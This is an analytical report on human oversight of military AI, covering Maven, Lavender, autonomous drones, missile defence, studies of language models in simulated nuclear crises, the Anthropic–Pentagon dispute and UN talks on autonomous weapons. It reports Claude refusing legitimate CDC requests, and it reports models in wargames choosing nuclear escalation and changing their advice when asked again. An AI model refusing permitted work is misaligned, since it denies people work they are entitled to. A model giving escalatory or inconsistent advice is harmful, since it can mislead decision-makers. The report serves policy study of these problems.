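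The games also leave out the enemy. They draw the value of an action at random, but an attacker can study the supervisor and exploit his habits. If the attacker sends missiles along airline routes, the good supervisor may stop half of the justified shots instead of 5 per cent. Even if he still catches 80 per cent of the machine's errors, oversight then lowers the weapon's value from 4.5 to 3.75.

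## Learning systems in targeting, drones and missile defence, 2017–2026

The supervisor in the off-switch formula stops the same share of bad actions no matter how many the machine proposes or how fast, which real supervisors can't do. Targeting software can now propose more targets than officers have time to check, and some drones continue an attack after losing the radio link needed to stop them. The United States is also planning a missile defence that would have to fire within a minute or two.

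Armed forces disclose little about how people use these systems. Anews notes that public information does not always show how involved humans were in individual attacks.

| System | What the machine does | What a person approves | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, US targeting software | Recognises objects and proposes targets | Each strike, according to US officials | How long reviewers look, and how many errors they catch |
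| Lavender, Israeli software | Scores people as likely militants, according to officers; links intelligence records, according to the army | Each target | How carefully officers check |
| Drone with final-approach guidance | Follows and hits an object that the pilot has marked | The target, before the link fails | How often it hits something else |
| Drone that searches for targets | Chooses what to attack | The launch and, at most, the area and type of target | Whether a particular attack had a pilot |
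| Golden Dome, planned US missile defence | Would track missiles and direct interceptors | Possibly only the conditions for firing | Who would authorise a shot |

### Too many targets to check

The Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The software learned from labelled images to pick out objects such as vehicles. Google supplied some of it but let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, supplied mainly by the software company Palantir. The system combines images and reports on a map and helps officers match targets to weapons.

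In February 2024 Maven helped American forces find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that people checked the software's results. Bloomberg also reported figures from an Army unit whose analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven's rate was about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. A reviewer can reject a truck that Maven has labelled as a tank, but a reviewer who relies on Maven to search the images will overlook the tanks it missed.

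Maven's main advantage is speed. The Georgetown research centre CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it had matched the targeting staff of more than 2,000 employed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If one person handled each decision, 20 people would have an average of 72 seconds for each.

Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. In an hour, 20 people can check 120 proposals. If they choose them at random and catch 80 per cent of the errors they examine, they will stop about one of the ten wrong attacks. If the software flags doubtful cases well enough that the 120 include eight of the ten errors, they will stop about six. Either way, the other 880 attacks would go ahead without a proper check unless the commander accepted fewer targets.

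American forces also used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions. That assurance does not establish how many targets each person reviewed or how much time they had. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report from March that the bombing campaign was using Claude, Anthropic's language model.

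The most detailed claims about review times come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army's Gospel software recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said it produced 100 targets a day in 2021, while the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender. They said it scored Gaza's residents by their resemblance to known militants and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. After officers checked a sample and found the labels about 90 per cent accurate, the army let them act on the lists without examining the underlying evidence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

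The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the labels would be wrong. Checking that a target is male rejects no correct targets, so by the off-switch formula it is better than no check. But it can catch only errors that involve women, so a man who merely shares a militant's name would pass. If one wrong label in ten falls on a woman, the check stops 370 mistakes and misses 3,330.

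The officers are anonymous, and the army has an obvious interest in denying their account. Human control depends more on how officers used Lavender than on whether it is a database or a scoring program. Someone who looks at a list of a man's contacts for 20 seconds can make much the same mistake as someone who looks at a score. The army could resolve much of the dispute by releasing logs that show which records officers opened before each approval, and for how long.

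### No channel for a stop command

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, pilots steer small explosive drones by live video. The link often fails near the target, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind trees or a hill. Both sides therefore fit some drones with software that keeps them flying towards an object the pilot has marked on screen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

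The pilot is in the loop when he marks the target, but once the link fails, nobody is on the loop, able to monitor the attack and stop it. Suppose he marks a truck from a kilometre away, the drone flies at 25 metres a second and the link fails at once. Nobody can stop the attack for the next 40 seconds, in which time a person walking from a nearby house could cover about 55 metres and reach the truck. An artillery shell may be in the air for just as long, and the gunner can't recall it either. Unlike a shell, though, a drone with image-tracking software might switch to a different truck if the first one drove behind a building and another came out.

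Someone has to decide in advance what the drone will do when the link fails. It could crash, fly home, continue to the marked object or look for a new one. Crashing or flying home would protect bystanders, but it would effectively give the enemy an off-switch, because a jammer could then stop every drone. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, an army without the guidance software would need nearly seven drones for each successful attack, instead of one or two.

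A drone that looks for a new target takes over much more of the decision. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones there were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any particular attack had happened that way. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself, though Ukraine is not a neutral source. Wreckage may show what software a drone carried but not whether a pilot chose the target.

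For such a drone, the only protection is a limit set before launch, such as a small area, a short flight, or a type of target that civilian vehicles don't resemble.

### No time to decide

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence that his administration later renamed Golden Dome. The order calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles while their engines are still burning, as some planners wanted in the 1980s. It contains no rule about who may authorise a shot, and in the earlier illustration of a missile attack there were 57 seconds to decide.

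Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, has described the human role mostly in terms of its limits. In a March 2026 podcast interview, he gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a human operator might not be able to make out the target, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would take place in space, against something attacking the United States.

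Michael is probably right about the operator, but his second point assumes that the system has identified the object correctly. Countries and companies launched more than 250 rockets into orbit in 2024. If the software mistook one launch in 1,000 for an attack, it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every four years.

An officer with 57 seconds could seldom correct that mistake. A list of announced launches could often prevent it, because software can immediately check a launch's site and time against the list. The list would not help with a secret launch or an unannounced missile test. For those, people would have to decide beforehand how many missiles, from where and in which direction, would count as an attack.

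### Language models in simulated crises

Maven's image recognition and the drones' guidance software perform narrow tasks. Language models can summarise intelligence and suggest what a government should do next, so they may influence decisions before any weapon is involved. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep that promise and still choose from options a model drafted.

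In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from written options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

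At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (limited strikes) in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

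*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower rate of nuclear use with a different design. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

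The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Nuclear threats and use together averaged 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. The researchers do not call this gap bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies.

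The length of Payne's games explains part of the gap between the two studies. With two players choosing on each turn, a game contained about 31 choices on average. If players had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from rivals provoking each other, the accidents and Payne's scenarios, in some of which players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Only GPT-5.2 appeared in both studies.

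The models often changed their advice when asked the same question again, which is the more worrying result for an officer who has to judge that advice. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would get a confident paragraph, with no sign that the model might recommend something else if asked again.

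A user could ask the model the same question five times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that the advice was good, because all five answers would come from the same model and could share its errors. Gemini, for example, gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

Neither study shows what a government using these models would do. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and Jensen and colleagues did not let models ask for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Neither study had human players for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did, and Payne describes its models as significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States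 and China. No experiment described here measured whether an officer would reject a model's bad advice.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense (now called the Department of War by the administration) barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

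Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He wrote in February 2026 that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had told Amodei two days earlier that the concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might, for example, enable spying or sabotage. He also said he might use emergency powers to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent,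 since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that no such company would "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Hegseth then made the designation under two laws.

Anthropic feared that Claude would select the wrong target and nobody would stop it, while the department feared that Claude would stop when it should not. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the department's concern that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

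Anthropic itself had little power to stop the department from using Claude in a particular way. The District Court found that the company's limits on use were purely contractual and that it could not directly see how the department used Claude. A monitor in the government version recorded a risk score for each request, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

Anthropic could, however, train a model to refuse requests. A refusal takes effect immediately, but no person decides on it at the time, and a soldier who thinks it mistaken may have no way to overrule it. The department pointed to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The agency was using the commercial version, so the incident is weak evidence about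 the military version, but it shows that trained refusals can block legitimate work.

Courts have disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation before her was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

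By then the department was replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected to finish moving its classified work within weeks.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

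Michael restated the department's position on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" The restrictions he described were much broader than the two the District Court found in dispute. He also said the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

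His stronger argument is that a commander who relies on a model in his plans needs to know that its supplier won't change its behaviour during a war. A contract could deal with much of that concern by fixing the version and requiring notice of changes. It would not address Amodei's objection that the existing version was not good enough. The department could address that by publishing how often a model selects the wrong target in realistic tests, and how often its operators notice.

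### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, and its published limits resemble those Anthropic refused to drop. According to a company statement of 8 July, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI also wrote that the role of companies like itself "is to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The article described these limits as still in place on 26 November.

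The contract wording that OpenAI published in early 2026 set a narrower limit than Anthropic's terms. It barred the department from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. US policy does not require a person to approve every attack, so this wording could permit a weapon that Anthropic's terms would have forbidden. The department can also change the policy on which the limit depends. These differences may explain why the department accepted OpenAI's limits and not Anthropic's.

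OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so they would run in data centres and not on the weapons themselves. A drone that has lost its radio link could not use such a model to choose a target. However, this restriction does not prevent a headquarters from using the model to propose a thousand targets an hour.

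## Rules on human control of weapons, 2012–2026

How much OpenAI's published limit restricts the Department of Defense depends on existing rules on human control. Governments have drafted several sets of rules since 2012, and most call for someone to be able to switch a weapon off or confine it in advance. They contain fewer requirements about what that person can see, and almost none about how long the person has to act on it.

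### The American rules

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies on realistic testing, training, legal review and, for most new autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before deployment. It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

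The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. But a system's status doesn't show whether it is accurate. A Patriot console can correctly show that the radar, launchers and computer are all working while it labels a friendly jet as a missile.

The directive addresses time only in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable" damage occurs. It sets no minimum number of seconds. It also exempts supervised weapons from the extra senior review if they defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks and fire only at equipment. This is reasonable because such weapons protect the people around them and the armed forces have long experience with them. But the exemption seems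 to include some of the weapons that give supervisors the least time, such as Patriot batteries guarding a base. A Patriot crew had about a minute to catch the mistake that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003.

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the most explicit call for an off-switch in American policy, but it works only if somebody notices the behaviour. It also doesn't cover dangerous behaviour that the designers intended, such as treating every silent aircraft as hostile. Another principle, "traceable", calls for relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, which helps them assess what a system is doing but doesn't give them more time to intervene.

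The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, so unlike the directive, it applies to software that only proposes targets. It mentions deactivation as one example of a safeguard. It also asks states to train the people who use or approve AI well enough to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This is a more realistic approach to supervision than only requiring an off switch, though research suggests that simple practice does not prevent complacency.

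### Judgment and control

Campaigners wanted a stricter standard than the directive's. The British organisation Article 36 began promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the phrase spread through talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states.

"Appropriate" human judgment can vary with the circumstances, and for a ship's close-in gun it may amount to deciding when to switch the gun on. "Meaningful" human control implies a minimum that every weapon has to meet. Judgment also differs from control, because judgment is a decision someone makes and control is power over what happens afterwards.

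Suppose a commander sends a weapon to spend an hour searching ten square kilometres for enemy radars, with no radio link. He has studied the area, knows the weapon's error rate and has good reason to think no civilians are there. Twenty minutes later, a column of refugees stops beside one of the radars. The commander has arguably exercised an appropriate level of judgment, but he can't call the weapon off to protect the refugees.

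The United States pointed out in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still approve its proposals by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. The Israeli officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had complete control in this sense. An off-switch needs both judgment and control, because the operator has to decide to use it and be able to do so.

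Philosophers have tried to define meaningful human control by whether a system responds to people's reasons, but diplomats have mostly argued about wording. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session in early September, records a dispute over word order. The draft called for "human judgement and control", and the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan feared that without "human" before "control", a state could claim that the machine was controlling itself. Britain thought human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a weapon might need.

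Ireland proposed that people "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway said the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon when the law requires one because circumstances have changed.

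Pakistan most clearly distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If care is enough, a commander who prepared diligently has met his obligation whatever the weapon then does, even if no one can stop it.

Singapore's objection is sound for an interceptor that flies for 12 seconds, and armies already accept missiles that nobody can recall after launch. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches for an hour. In that time a person can walk five kilometres into the search area, so what the commander knew at launch may no longer be true. A workable rule could tie the required capacity to how long the weapon operates and set tight limits in advance on weapons too fast to stop. Norway and Nigeria wanted the text to mention one such limit, on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself, and Norway suggested that people should have to reauthorise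 the weapon once it reaches that limit.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts under the CCW spent 30 days over three years drafting "elements" of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), came closer than the American texts to covering what an off-switch requires. Under the draft, states would provide understandable interfaces, train operators in the weapon's limits, counter automation bias, and restrict targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. They would also ensure that people could deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself.

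Because of the "and/or", a weapon that switched itself off after an hour would have met the clause even if nobody could stop it earlier. A self-destruct timer limits the total harm, but it does not protect the refugees who arrive after 20 minutes. The draft also used "should" for these measures, so they were recommendations.

The group adopted its final elements by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. It also reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on cuts, which removed references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

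Other delegations described further losses the following week, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil regretted that the text no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission among the missing elements. Both provisions would have partly made up for a poor off-switch, because people have less need to stop a weapon that behaves predictably and cannot change its own mission.

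A small change in the draft's wording bears directly on Wiener's objection. Under the December draft, states had to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new version would ensure only that these "can be understood". The commander of the automated gun beside the road could have understood the gun by reading the engineers' test report, so the new wording might be satisfied even though he never read it.

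On 1 September, the draft still included a clause on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Neither the chair's later summary of the agreed elements nor the campaigners' list of cuts mentions this clause, so whether it was kept is unclear from them.

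| Text | Power to stop | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Clear procedures for turning functions off | Understandable controls, system status, training | Supervised weapons: before "unacceptable" damage |
| US principles, 2020 | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Staff understand the technology | Nothing |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Deactivation as an example of a safeguard | Training in limits and automation bias | Nothing |
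| CCW draft, December 2025 | Deactivation, self-destruction or both | Understandable interfaces, training, measures against automation bias | Deactivation "in a timely manner" |
| CCW elements, September 2026 | Control and human judgment; deactivation unclear | Use and effects that "can be understood" | Nothing in the chair's summary |

The agreed definition also limits the scope of the elements, because it covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without a person's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended it to do. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even when its crew approves every shot. But targeting software such as Maven or Lavender seems to fall outside the definition because it leaves the attack to people, even if they look at each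 target only briefly.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that there was no convincing case for new prohibitions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the form. Russia also argued, much as Arkin does, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to prevent. The United States was more interested in further work, but wanted it to address how existing rules apply and to proceed through voluntary exchanges about national practice. Israel considers existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard.

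This position is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. The law of war already forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the target. A commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do in a town may not lawfully release it there. Existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the most influential supporter of a treaty, told the experts that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

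The ICRC thinks states need more specific rules on human control of weapons. In 2021 it asked that people supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts more emphasis on limits that people set before an attack. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

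The second restriction would reduce what an operator needs to know. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers. An autonomous weapon sent after the bus may arrive once it has returned to civilian use, so somebody would have to notice the change and call the weapon off. A tank is far less likely to become civilian during the weapon's flight. However, the restriction would prevent armies from sending autonomous weapons against infantry, or against trucks and bridges that the enemy is using.

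Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people and any that people cannot meaningfully control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued in a March statement to the experts that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control. Austria made a more practical case for a treaty, warning that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

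Austria has a point, because general rules set out the result a commander must achieve but not whether ten seconds and a red square are enough for the sergeant who is supposed to prevent a mistake. If each state decides that for itself, an inquiry will find it hard to show that anyone broke a rule. But a treaty would improve on this only if it specified what is enough. If the September elements became binding word for word, states would have to maintain control and human judgment but, as far as the chair's summary shows, would not have to give the supervisor any particular amount of time.

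### Verification and rivals

Sceptics also doubt that anybody could check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warhead, but a crew can switch a Patriot battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode at its console without changing how the launcher looks. A drone that needs a pilot's approval may no longer need it after a software update. Inspectors would probably need source code or training data, but Türkiye has already put on record that nothing in the elements should require states to share them.

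A treaty could require weapons to keep logs during an attack, like the tapes from USS Vincennes. These would help establish afterwards whether a supervisor had the information and time to intervene. But the attacking state would hold the logs, and would be reluctant to show an enemy how its weapons work.

States have made agreements without inspections before, with mixed results. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly running an enormous weapons programme. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, yet no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. However, blinding lasers were never very important to winning a war, whereas autonomous drones may be.

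Singapore told the preparatory meeting that many would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines provides some evidence for and against this view. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did, and many destroyed their stocks. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia.

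Some rules would disadvantage a state that complied alone much more than others. If a treaty required a working radio link until impact, an army under heavy jamming might need about five times as many drones for each successful attack as an enemy that ignored the treaty. Few armies would accept that in a war for survival. Rules that make weapons show why they labelled something hostile, or make crews practise with planted faults, require money and training time, but an enemy that ignored them would gain much less. The argument about rivals is therefore a serious objection to some restrictions on autonomy but a poor one to requirements about information.

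### The decision of 21 November 2026

By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states wanted negotiations on a treaty. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128 members. In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of those states must be outside the CCW. An "instrument" need not be legally binding, so the 163 states may not all want a treaty.

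The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to obstruct tighter limits. The CCW decides by consensus, so the majority could not overrule the opposing states.

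Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend a legal status for it, and one option is a binding protocol to the CCW. This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025).

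Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She told reporters that the way to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations, according to Anews. A majority there could begin them without the agreement of the United States or Russia, but could not make either country join the resulting treaty. Both countries would take part in talks within the CCW, where either could block the recommendation due in 2028.
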